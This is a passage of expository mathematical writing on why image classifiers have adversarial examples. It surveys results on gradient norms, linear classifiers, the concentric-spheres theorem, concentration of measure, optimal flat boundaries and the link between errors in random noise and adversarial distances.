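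Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that adversarial training on small ℓ∞ perturbations is equivalent, to first order, to adding a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. This penalty directly discourages weights whose contributions cancel on natural images. When they trained the networks on PGD examples, vulnerability grew more slowly with n, and it stopped growing when the training was strong enough. Accuracy suffered little until the growth was nearly gone, then began to fall. At equal accuracy, the networks for all four image sizes were about equally vulnerable, as if each network first shrank its images back to 32 × 32.

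The other concerns average pooling, a layer that replaces each small block of values with its average and so gives every value in the block equal weight. Networks with average pooling were harder to attack than networks that skipped values or kept only the largest in each block, at nearly the same accuracy. The improvement was smaller than the theory predicted, and after training the gradients were about ten times larger than at initialisation.

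On training images, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient fell during training and stopped depending on n, even without adversarial training, while on test images it rose and remained proportional to √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took this as a sign that, away from the training data, a network's gradients return to something like what they were before training. Part of the gap may have a simpler cause, because the loss gradient shrinks when a network becomes confident of the right answer, as it does on its training images. The last gains in test accuracy came with a large increase in vulnerability, so stopping training earlier made the networks more robust. This is consistent with the idea that overfitting contributes to the problem.

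### Exact results for linear classifiers

For linear classifiers, the ratio can be turned into an exact probability. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, consider a true rule with weights w* and a classifier that has learned the weights ŵ. They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's answer but leaves the true score w*·x unchanged, which rules out perturbations that turn the input into a real member of the other class. The perturbation must then be at right angles to w*, so the attacker can exploit only ŵ⊥, the part of ŵ that is at right angles to w*. With an ℓ2 budget, a consistent attack on x exists exactly when

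ε‖ŵ⊥‖₂ ≥ |ŵ·x|

If the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the probability that a random input satisfies this condition is

2Φ(ε‖ŵ⊥‖₂ / √(ŵᵀΣŵ)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The denominator √(ŵᵀΣŵ) is the standard deviation of the clean score. The probability therefore depends only on the ratio that Tanay and Griffin had asked about, and all correlations between the inputs enter through Σ.

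Suppose the n inputs are independent with variance 1/n each, so that a typical input vector has length 1, and ŵ is at an angle of 60° to w*. With ε = 0.01, or 1% of that length, the probability that a consistent attack exists is 7% at n = 100, 61% at n = 10,000 and almost 100% at n = 1,000,000. For any fixed ε, this probability tends to 1 as n grows, unless ŵ and w* point in exactly the same direction. Training data can bring them closer, but if the number of examples grows only in proportion to n, even the best estimate generally leaves some angle between them.

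Correlated inputs have the effect that the copied pixels suggest. In an exactly solvable model, Vilucchio and colleagues kept the total variance fixed and increasingly concentrated it in a few directions, with w* along the direction of highest variance. Attacks became less likely for every classifier they considered. The model also showed boundary tilting, because among classifiers at the same angle to w*, those whose error ŵ⊥ lay in low-variance directions were easier to attack than those whose error lay in high-variance directions.

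Adding inputs to a linear classifier also adds weights, so the effect of n is hard to separate from the effect of overparameterisation, which means having more adjustable weights than a task requires. Vilucchio and colleagues studied this with a model in which a fixed number of hidden factors determine the true label. The classifier receives noisy features of these factors, and once there are more features than factors, the extra features contain only noise. The attacker perturbs the factors, and the classifier is trained to resist attacks, using the best training settings.

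Whether extra features help depends on which errors one counts. The consistent robust error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong either before or after a consistent attack. The consistent boundary error is the share that it gets right before the attack and wrong after it. Over the range that Vilucchio and colleagues plotted, adding features lowered the robust error but slightly raised the boundary error. The difference between the two is the ordinary error rate, so the extra features must have made the classifier more accurate on clean inputs.

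Both trends reverse when the number of features becomes extremely large compared with the number of training examples. The consistent robust error then rises and the boundary error falls. Vilucchio and colleagues suggest that this reversal may explain why experiments on large networks have given conflicting results on whether overparameterisation makes them easier to fool. Their exact results assume normally distributed data and a linear classifier, but a trained two-layer network showed the same qualitative trends on data from the same data model.

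## 2018: the concentration explanation

Every calculation so far starts from a classifier's weights or gradients. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on robustness that depends on neither. It holds for every classifier that makes errors on a particular dataset, which gave their paper its original title, *Adversarial Spheres*.

### Two concentric spheres

Each input is a random point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which one the point is on. The task is artificial, but researchers can generate as many inputs as they like, choose the dimension n freely and know the right answer for every point.

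Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of rectified linear units on 50 million such points. It made no errors on 20 million new ones, half from each sphere. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, moving the point back onto its own sphere after every step, so the perturbed point kept its true class and could still occur in the data. The attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18, much less than the 1.25 between the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere.

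Some researchers had suggested that adversarial examples lie outside the distribution of natural inputs, and had built defences on that idea. The spheres are a counterexample, because every error this attack finds lies within the distribution.

The team also trained the same kind of network at smaller n, with the spheres still 0.3 apart. Below n = 100, the attack found no errors after enough training, although a failed attack doesn't prove there were none. At n = 100, the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7, compared with 0.18 at n = 500.

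### The theorem and the isoperimetric inequality

The theorem concerns the inner sphere. Let E be the set of points there that a classifier gets wrong, p its accuracy there (at least 50%), and d(E) the average ℓ2 distance from a random point to the nearest point of E. Then d(E) is at most of order

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used above for the normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a normally distributed quantity stays below 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time.

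The proof relies on an isoperimetric inequality. In the classical version, a ball has the smallest surface area of all bodies with the same volume, so adding a thin layer all round increases its volume the least. On the surface of a sphere, the corresponding shape is a cap, the set of all points within a fixed distance of a pole. Among all sets that cover a given share of the sphere, a cap has the smallest area within distance r of it, for every r.

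A cap is therefore the best arrangement of errors for a classifier. To obtain d(E), one can take the share of points that lie farther than r from E and integrate it over all r. A cap makes this share as large as possible at every r, so no other error set of the same size is farther away on average. Splitting the errors into scattered pockets only brings them closer to most points. (A cap is also the part of a sphere that a plane cuts off, which links the theorem to linear classifiers.)

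The last step is to calculate how far a typical point is from a cap. A single coordinate is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap that holds 1% of the sphere begins about 2.33/√n above the equator. Random points are equally likely to lie above or below the equator, so their average distance to the cap is also about 2.33/√n. The table gives this leading term for several error rates.

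| Error rate | n = 500 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 0.01% | 0.17 | 0.037 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.048 |

Making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles the limit on their distance. At an error rate of one in 10 million, the limit for n = 500 is 0.23, so the network's measured distance of 0.18 is possible even though no errors appeared in 20 million tests. The network's true error rate is unknown and may be lower, which would raise the limit.

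Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, with three architectures and five training set sizes, to see how close they came to the limit. The largest network had eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate. On this dataset, then, a better architecture could not have made a network much more robust without reducing its error rate.

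A typical misclassified point is also close to a correctly classified one, because correctly classified points make up most of the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples on the spheres have no property that a detector could use to distinguish them from ordinary errors.

### Classifiers without errors

The theorem applies to a classifier of any form, as long as it makes some errors. The spheres are easy to separate perfectly for any n, because a classifier can compare the input's length with 1.15. Moving an input along its sphere doesn't change its length, so a perturbation must leave the sphere to fool this rule, and it must have a length of at least 0.15.

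Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that is able to learn such a rule. Its hidden units square their inputs. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, the network computes

a₁z₁² + … + aₙzₙ²

and answers "outer sphere" if the sum exceeds 1. It classifies every point correctly exactly when all the coefficients aᵢ lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. When the researchers supplied fresh data throughout training, all 500 coefficients ended up in this range and the network had no adversarial examples on either sphere. High dimension therefore doesn't produce adversarial examples by itself; it brings existing errors close to most inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the spheres result as holding even for an optimal classifier, but this network is a counterexample.

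With only a million training points, the quadratic network again made no errors in 20 million tests, but more than 300 of its coefficients were outside the range. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at no more than about 10⁻¹¹. The wrong coefficients can cause so few errors because they average out on a typical input.

Suppose half the coefficients are 1.2 and the other half are 0.4, so all 500 are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so the sum is about 0.8 and the network correctly classifies the point as inner. The network makes an error only if the first group has more than three quarters of the squared length, which is true of fewer than one random point in 10¹⁵. But an attacker can cause this error by rotating a typical point 15 degrees, which moves it a distance of only 0.26.

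Training doesn't reliably remove such errors, because they contribute almost nothing to the average loss that it minimises. In one run, Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network with all correct coefficients. Further training lowered the average loss, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

Besides using more data, one can use a different method. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a way to build a nearly perfect classifier for the two spheres from a modest amount of data, and it makes almost no errors even under attack. The argument uses the typical distances between random points, which are about 1.41 on the inner sphere, 1.84 on the outer sphere and 1.64 from one sphere to the other. These distances are enough to determine the class, but a nearest-neighbour classifier usually gets outer points wrong because their closest training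 point is usually an inner one.

The theorem explains why errors lie so close to most inputs, but not why training leaves any errors at all. For the spheres, that depends on the training data and the training method, which are not part of the theorem.

### Perfect classifiers on the unit cube

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube rather than on a sphere. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a theorem for this case. The theorem covers even perfect classifiers because the paper uses the corrupted instance definition, under which they can have adversarial examples too.

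Each class c has a probability density on the cube, and U_c is the largest value that this density takes. A uniform distribution over the whole cube has U_c = 1, and any other distribution has a larger value. The theorem applies to every class whose label the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube, which leaves out at most one class. If x is a random input from class c, then with probability at least

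1 − U_c × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

either the classifier gets x wrong or x has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε. (The statement in the original paper has −2πε² in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues traced this to a misprint and took the correct exponent from the proof.)

The proof begins with the part of the cube where the classifier gives an answer other than c. This part has a volume of at least one half, so almost every point of the cube is close to it. Only points farther than ε from it are safe from the attack, and their total volume is at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε). Since the density of class c is nowhere greater than U_c, the probability that x is safe is at most U_c times this bound.

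The volume estimate needs an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, where the best shape depends on the volume and on ε, instead of always being a cap as on the sphere. Shafahi and colleagues therefore started from the normal distribution, for which half-spaces are the best shapes. Applying Φ to each coordinate turns normally distributed points into uniformly distributed points in the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so this step shrinks every distance to at most 0.4 times its original length.

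Suppose that each of ten classes is spread evenly over its own tenth of the cube, so that U_c = 10. The theorem then guarantees that at least 93% of inputs at ε = 1, and 99.9% at ε = 1.5, are either misclassified or within ε of a point the classifier labels differently. These percentages don't depend on n, but the root-mean-square change per value does. For ε = 1.5, it is 0.015 at n = 10,000 and 0.004 at n = 150,528.

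### The density bound

The guarantee depends on U_c staying moderate as n grows. If a class is confined to a smaller cube with sides of length 0.9, the cube's volume is 0.9ⁿ, so U_c is at least 1/0.9ⁿ. At n = 10,000 this is about 10⁴⁵⁷, and the formula gives a probability above zero only when ε exceeds about 18. That is a root-mean-square change of 0.18 per value, which would be easy to see in a picture. A modest restriction on each coordinate is therefore enough to remove the guarantee for small perturbations. The restriction removes only this proof that a robust classifier can't exist, and doesn't show that one does.

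The theorem applies to any way of labeling the points in the cube, including the way people would label them. If the density bounds for photographs were moderate, tiny changes to a photograph would often alter what people see in it. This almost never happens, so the bounds for photographs must be very large, as later measurements on images also suggest.

The guarantee is weaker with an ℓ∞ budget. The formula is the same, but ε can't usefully exceed 1, the whole range of a pixel, and in the ten-class example the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 0.57, whatever the value of n. Shafahi and colleagues found that some sets do expand slowly under an ℓ∞ budget, so this weakness is not just a fault of the proof. For example, if a set consists of all points whose first coordinate is below one half, a budget of ε adds only a share ε of the cube.

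A sharper version of the theorem uses the fact that a classifier with many labels can assign only a small volume to each. With 1,000 equal classes that fill the cube evenly and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, it guarantees that at least 58% of inputs are misclassified or open to attack. This figure doesn't grow with n either.

A classifier that can answer "I don't know" can also avoid the theorem's conclusion, because it doesn't have to assign most of the cube to any real class. An attacker could still push images into the "I don't know" region, which would make the classifier less useful but not wrong.

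### Copied pixels again

Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of n by replacing each pixel of the MNIST digits with a b × b block of identical pixels. After ordinary training, classifiers were much easier to attack on the enlarged digits, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found with enlarged photographs. But enlarging the digits does not reduce the best achievable robustness. Shafahi and colleagues proved that if every classifier for the original digits is vulnerable with some probability at an ℓ2 budget of ε, then every classifier for the enlarged digits is vulnerable with the same probability at bε, and vice versa.

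One direction of the proof applies a robust classifier for small images to large ones after averaging each block back into a single pixel. The averaging shrinks any perturbation's ℓ2 length by a factor of at least b. The other direction enlarges small images by copying their pixels, then classifies them. The large images have a budget of bε and b² times as many pixels, so the root-mean-square change per pixel is the same at both sizes, as in Tanay and Griffin's test with linear classifiers.

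Adversarially trained networks behaved as this result predicts. Each time the side length doubled, from 28 to 56 and then to 112 pixels, the ℓ2 size of the perturbations needed to fool them also doubled. The extra vulnerability after ordinary training therefore came from the training, not from a limit imposed by the data. Copying pixels confines the digits to a very thin part of the larger cube, so U_c in the density theorem grows and cancels the effect of the larger n.

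Shafahi and colleagues then compared the 56 × 56 digits (n = 3,136) with the CIFAR-10 photographs (n = 3,072). Both datasets have ten classes, yet the photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They attributed this to the greater variety of the photographs, which fill more of the cube and so should have lower density bounds, U_c. However, they did not measure U_c, and photographs are also harder to classify than digits. The comparison therefore shows that n is not the only influence on how easily images can be attacked, but it doesn't establish what caused the difference.

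### Any concentrated distribution

The sphere and the cube are special cases of a more general result. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) showed in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that concentration of measure alone is enough to bring errors close to most inputs, even where nobody knows the best shape. They describe a distribution by its concentration function α(r), which is the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than r from any set that holds at least half of the probability.

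If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(r), then more than half of all inputs lie within r of an error. Suppose instead that the inputs farther than r from every error held at least half of the probability. Then all but a share α(r) of inputs would lie within r of this set. Errors make up more than α(r) of inputs, so at least one error would lie within r of an input in the set, which is a contradiction.

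The inputs within distance r of an error make up more than half of the probability, so the definition applies to them too. An attacker who can move an input by up to r + s can therefore reach an error from all but a share α(s) of inputs.

On the sphere, α(r) is at most 2e^(−nr²/2). For any classifier with an error rate of 1% at n = 10,000, the first step shows that more than half of the points lie within about 0.033 of an error, and the second shows that 99% lie within about 0.065. The exact calculation with a cap gives 0.047 for the same 99%. The general argument gives a somewhat weaker bound, but it applies to many more distributions.

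It also shows that at n = 10,000, a classifier can keep half of the points on the sphere farther than 0.1 from every error only if its error rate is below about 4 × 10⁻²². For a fixed distance, this threshold shrinks exponentially as n grows.

Mahloujifar and colleagues list many distributions whose concentration functions fall at the same rate as the sphere's, after scaling distances so that typical points stay a fixed distance apart. The list includes the normal distribution and the uniform distributions on the cube and the solid ball. It also includes every distribution with independent coordinates, if the size of a perturbation is the number of coordinates it changes. In that case, with n = 10,000 coordinates and an error rate of 1%, an attacker can cause errors on 99% of inputs by changing about 300 coordinates. The number needed grows as √n, so its share of the input shrinks as n increases.

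These proofs show that the errors exist but give no practical way to find them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives polynomial-time attacks for inputs with independent coordinates, provided that errors are not too rare. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the isoperimetric approach to convolutional networks with random weights.

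### What each theorem assumes

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry and says it probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. How far any of these theorems applies to a real classifier depends on the following conditions.

| Theorem | Inputs | Classifier | What lies close to most inputs |
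|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a high-dimensional sphere | Any classifier that makes errors on at most half of the sphere | An input that the classifier gets wrong, in ℓ2 distance |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Each class has a density on the unit cube, with a bound U_c that does not grow too fast with n | Any classifier, even a perfect one, that gives the class in question at most half of the cube | An input with a different label from the original's class; the guarantee is strong in ℓ2 distance and weak in ℓ∞ |
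| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any distribution that is concentrated in the chosen distance | Any classifier whose error rate exceeds the concentration function at the given budget | An input that the classifier gets wrong, in the chosen distance |

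## 2018 to 2019: both explanations applied to a flat boundary

The 2018 theorems hold for boundaries of any shape, while the 2014 calculation is exact only for a flat one. Both apply to a linear classifier that makes errors on normally distributed inputs. In this case, one can compute the distance to the nearest error exactly and see what each explanation contributes to it.

### The distance from a typical input to a half-space of errors

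Suppose that all inputs belong to one class and that each input has n independent values, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier gets an input x wrong when w·x exceeds a threshold t, so its error set is a half-space. Let μ be its error rate.

The sum w·x also follows a normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. For the error rate to be μ, the threshold must lie c standard deviations above the mean, at t = cσ‖w‖₂, where c = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ). An error rate of 1% gives c ≈ 2.33.

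For the median input, w·x is 0, so an attacker has to raise the sum by t. An ℓ2 budget of ε raises it by at most ε‖w‖₂. The median ℓ2 distance to an error is therefore

cσ‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₂ = cσ

The weights cancel, and n does not appear. The input dimension matters only when the distance is compared with the length of a typical input, which is σ√n. The distance divided by that length is c/√n.

With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker raises the sum by up to ε‖w‖₁, and the median distance is

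cσ‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₁ = cσ/√k, where k = (‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂)²

The number k is the effective number of coefficients. It equals n if all weights are equally large and 1 if only one weight is non-zero. For w = (3, 4) it is 49/25, or 1.96. The table gives the distances for an error rate of 1%.

| | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical length of an input | 10σ | 100σ | 388σ |
| ℓ2 distance, any weights | 2.33σ | 2.33σ | 2.33σ |
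| ℓ2 distance ÷ typical length | 23% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| ℓ∞ distance, equal weights (k = n) | 0.23σ | 0.023σ | 0.006σ |
| ℓ∞ distance, one non-zero weight (k = 1) | 2.33σ | 2.33σ | 2.33σ |

For ℓ2 perturbations, the two explanations describe the same calculation. In high dimension, almost all of these inputs have a length close to σ√n, so they lie near a sphere of that radius. The boundary cuts off a cap that begins at a height of cσ above the centre, which is c/√n of the radius, as in the theorem of Gilmer and colleagues. In the concentration explanation, this height is small relative to the radius because most of the sphere lies near the equator. In the linear explanation, the terms of the sum w·x mostly cancel for a random input but all have the same sign for a well-chosen perturbation. An input's height above the equator is w·x/‖w‖₂, so an input lies near the equator exactly when its terms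 nearly cancel.

The two explanations differ when the perturbation budget is in ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is never larger than its ℓ2 norm, so an error within an ℓ2 distance of cσ is also within an ℓ∞ distance of cσ. The volume explanation guarantees only this bound, because the nearest error of the classifier with one non-zero weight is exactly cσ away in ℓ∞ at every n. If σ is 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker has to change that one pixel by 0.58, more than half of its range. Any further reduction in the distance depends on the classifier's weights. The reduction is by a factor of √k, which is large only if the weights are spread over many inputs.

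The size of k for a typical classifier depends on what counts as typical. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) computed the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ for weight vectors that point in a random direction. For large n this ratio is about 0.8√n, so k is about 0.64n. At n = 150,528, the ℓ∞ distance is then 0.0075σ, only slightly more than with equal weights. The sum can therefore build up even when the weights are unequal, as long as no small group of them dominates.

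Tanay and Griffin's ratio objection depends on the standard deviation of w·x. When pixels are copied and the copies have equal weights, this standard deviation increases, and so does the distance to the boundary.

### At a given error rate, a flat boundary is the best case

A flat boundary that cuts off 1% of a high-dimensional sphere has to pass close to the equator, but errors need not form a half-space. If errors cover 1% of a sheet of paper, the distance from a random point to the nearest error depends on how the errors are arranged. If they are all in one corner, most of the sheet is far from them, but if they are scattered across the sheet in thousands of specks, every point is close to one.

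The shape of the error set affects its distance from the inputs, but in high dimension no shape can make that distance large relative to the inputs' length. By the isoperimetric inequality, no error set with error rate μ has a median ℓ2 distance greater than cσ from these inputs. A half-space, which puts all the errors on one side of a flat boundary, reaches that limit. At n = 10,000 and an error rate of 1%, its median distance is only 2.3% of a typical input's length.

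Goodfellow and colleagues treated linearity as the flaw that makes networks vulnerable. But by the inequality, a flat boundary keeps errors as far away as any boundary with an error set of the same size, so bending the boundary helps only if it also removes errors. Goodfellow and colleagues had in mind curved classifiers that might make fewer errors, or none. On the two concentric spheres, a flat boundary does little better than guessing, but the curved rule that checks an input's length is always right. Linearity does harm there because it causes errors, and high dimension then places the errors close to most inputs.

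A flat boundary can be the best choice between two classes as well. Suppose that both classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with the same σ in every coordinate, one with average a and the other with average −a. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can shift every input by ε toward the other class's average. The classifier then has to separate two normal distributions whose averages are only ‖a‖₂ − ε from the midpoint, and no classifier can do this with an error rate below

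Φ(−(‖a‖₂ − ε)/σ)

The flat boundary halfway between the averages achieves this rate against every attack within the budget, so no curved boundary is more robust. Bhagoji (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used a general version of this argument to prove that linear classifiers are optimal for normally distributed data. This version measures how much of one class an attacker can move onto the other. If an attacker can move two inputs from different classes to the same point, no classifier gets both right under attack.

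The limit applies even to classifiers that make no errors on unperturbed inputs, but only if the classes are close enough together relative to the attacker's budget. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, contrasts it with results such as the sphere theorem, which derive vulnerability from ordinary test errors.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) showed that in certain cases every classifier close to the optimum has a nearly flat boundary. For two equally common classes and an ℓ2 attack budget, it also found that the same flat boundary is best with and without an attack, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict. If one class is more common, the best boundary under attack moves, and no classifier is optimal both with and without an attack.

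With an ℓ∞ budget, accuracy and robustness can conflict even when the classes are equally common. Without an attack, the best weights are proportional to the averages aᵢ. Dobriban and colleagues found that under attack, the best linear classifier's weights are proportional to the averages after soft-thresholding, which moves each aᵢ toward zero by ε and sets it to zero if |aᵢ| is at most ε. In the coordinates set to zero, the attacker can erase the difference between the classes, so a nonzero weight would make the classifier easier to attack without adding reliable information.

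In one example, n = 100, σ = 0.25, and the average is 0.5 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in each of the other 99. The best classifier for unattacked inputs uses all the coordinates, has k ≈ 87 and misclassifies about 4 inputs in a million. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 raises its error rate to 24%. Soft-thresholding leaves only the first weight, so k falls to 1. This classifier misclassifies 2.3% of inputs without an attack and 5.5% under attack. Both classifiers have flat boundaries and 100 coordinates available, but the second doesn't use the 99 weak coordinates that make the first both accurate and easy to attack.

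### How much larger random noise has to be

The cancellation that makes random noise much weaker than well-chosen signs can also be expressed as a distance. If an input is an ℓ2 distance r from a flat boundary, random noise must have a length of about r√n to reach it, because only about 1/√n of that length points along w. At n = 150,528, this is about 388 times the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

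An early version of the calculation appeared in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015). For a linear classifier with n = 2,500, random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as the worst perturbation before 1% of the noisy inputs were misclassified. In the half-space formula, noise of length L has a standard deviation of L/√n = L/50 along w, so 1% of it crosses a boundary at distance r when 2.33 × L/50 = r. This gives L ≈ 21r, which is consistent with the bound.

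Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result in two ways. They first considered attackers who can choose the worst perturbation, but only within a randomly selected subspace, which is the set of all combinations of a few random directions. If the subspace has s dimensions, the part of w that lies in it has about √(s/n) of the full length of w. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation of length

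r√(n/s)

With s = 1 the perturbation is random noise, and with s = n it is an ordinary attack. An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one an unrestricted attacker could use, and this may still be too faint to see. A classifier that is highly vulnerable to adversarial perturbations is therefore also vulnerable to perturbations that are mostly random.

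The second extension covers curved boundaries. Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. A flatter boundary allows a larger ball. The ball's radius has to be at least about 5n/s times the distance r for the formula to hold approximately. This condition is demanding for random noise because a random step moves mostly parallel to the boundary. Over a step of length r√n, a boundary with radius R can curve away by about nr²/(2R), which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than nr.

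To test whether real networks meet the condition, Fawzi and colleagues attacked four of them within random subspaces. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet photographs. The subspaces had between a hundredth and a quarter of the full space's dimensions. For each of 1,000 images per network, they measured the ratio of the smallest successful perturbation found in the subspace to the smallest found in the full space. The average ratio was never more than 10% above √(n/s), and for the two ImageNet networks it was within 4%.

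The attack can also work in a meaningful subspace instead of a random one. In one demonstration, the attacker could only add randomly shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" to a photograph. These copies spanned a subspace with about 1/228 of the image's dimensions. The attack still changed the classifier's answer, and the added words were too faint to notice.

For ℓ∞ noise, the gap depends on the weights. Franceschi and colleagues proved that random noise drawn uniformly from the ℓ∞ budget must be larger than the worst perturbation by a factor proportional to √k. If only one weight is non-zero, random noise and an attacker do about equally well, because only one coordinate's movement matters. For weights in a random direction, the factor is proportional to √n. An estimate based on random directions predicted the noise tolerance of VGG-19 well, which suggests that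 its gradients near the boundary spread over many pixels.

Rounding pixel values to fewer levels acts like random ℓ∞ noise. Franceschi and colleagues found that VGG-19 kept the same label for most ImageNet photographs when they rounded each value to 3 bits, or 8 levels. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that a classifier should ignore changes smaller than the precision of an 8-bit file. The network ignores changes that small, and even changes dozens of times larger, when they come from rounding, but it fails when someone chooses the sign of each pixel's change to mislead it.

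These results relate two distances but don't determine either one. They would still hold if the worst perturbation were as large as the image itself and random noise had to be √n times larger than that. Explaining why the worst perturbation is small also requires knowing how much noise a classifier tolerates.

### Predicting adversarial distances from errors in noise

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) measured that tolerance and used it to predict the adversarial distance. They made noisy copies of a clean image by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value. If the errors around the image form a half-space and the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is cσ away from the clean image, where c is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with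 probability μ.

The sphere in this argument is centred on a real image, and noisy copies of the image lie at a distance of about σ√n from it. This differs from the sphere in Gilmer and colleagues' theorem, where the points of the sphere are the inputs and the centre plays no part.

For CIFAR-10, where n = 3,072, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54. If this noise causes errors 1% of the time, the formula puts the nearest error 0.23 from the image, about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of 0.17, so the nearest error, still at 0.23, would be farther away than most noisy copies. In high dimension, then, even a 1% error rate in noise implies an adversarial example.

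Ford and colleagues tested five image classifiers. Three were CIFAR-10 networks: one trained normally, one trained on noisy images and one trained adversarially. The other two were Inception v3 networks for ImageNet, one trained with noise and one without. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. Most images lay close to the line that the half-space formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

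The formula can be much less accurate for a single image. Adding noise with σ = 0.08 and a typical length of 31.4 to the panda photograph made an ImageNet network classify it as "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of cases. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But when any wrong label was allowed, the attack found an error at 0.024, "indri" (a kind of lemur), which was much closer than the noise results suggested.

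The prediction also depends on the boundary being roughly flat, because the isoperimetric inequality does not apply to the clean image. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier correctly classifies every point within 5.71 of a clean image and misclassifies every point beyond that. Noise with σ = 0.1 exceeds that length 1% of the time, so the error rate in noise is the same as in the example above. But the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, compared with 0.23 for the half-space, so a half-space is far from the best case for that image.

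The noisy copies themselves must also lie close to the errors. Their median distance from the errors in this example is 0.16, even less than 0.23. Ford and colleagues tested the inequality on the same five networks by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each image and searching for the nearest error to each copy. The median distances were close to the maximum that the inequality allows. So no classifier with the same error rate in noise could be much more robust than these networks on noisy images, whatever the shape of its boundary.

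Real networks can depart from the half-space picture. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary one but was no more tolerant of noise, which Ford and colleagues explained by its boundary not being close to flat. On CIFAR-10, however, adversarial training also made the network more tolerant of noise, and that added tolerance accounted for most of its gain in robustness around noisy images.

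Training on noise also increased the distance to the nearest adversarial example, though less than adversarial training did. In the control experiments of 2014, noise gave almost no protection, and the half-space formula suggests that it was too weak for the attack. On MNIST, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.25 has an ℓ2 length of up to 7. If a flat boundary with equal weights lies at that distance, noise with a standard deviation of 3, three times the full range of a pixel, produces a 1% error rate. The control networks were trained on noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.25. A network that misclassified only 1% of images with that much noise could still have a boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 0.58, which an attacker can reach by changing each pixel by 0.02.

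Errors in stronger noise are hard to remove. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15 until it classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly. Its accuracy on noisy test images was only 77.5%, compared with 95% for an ordinary network on clean images. They also tested several published adversarial defences that other researchers had already broken. None of these defences made a classifier more tolerant of noise, so a simple test on noisy images would have revealed their weakness.

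### When random tests miss a nearby boundary

If random noise rarely reaches a boundary that an attacker can reach easily, then testing with noise can give false reassurance. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, proved how fast the chance of finding an error falls. For an input at distance r from a flat boundary, random points drawn evenly from a ball of radius R around the input cross the boundary with a probability of at most

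½(1 − r²/R²)^(n/2)

When R is ten times r, this is about one in 10 million at n = 3,072 and less than one in 10³²⁸ at n = 150,528.

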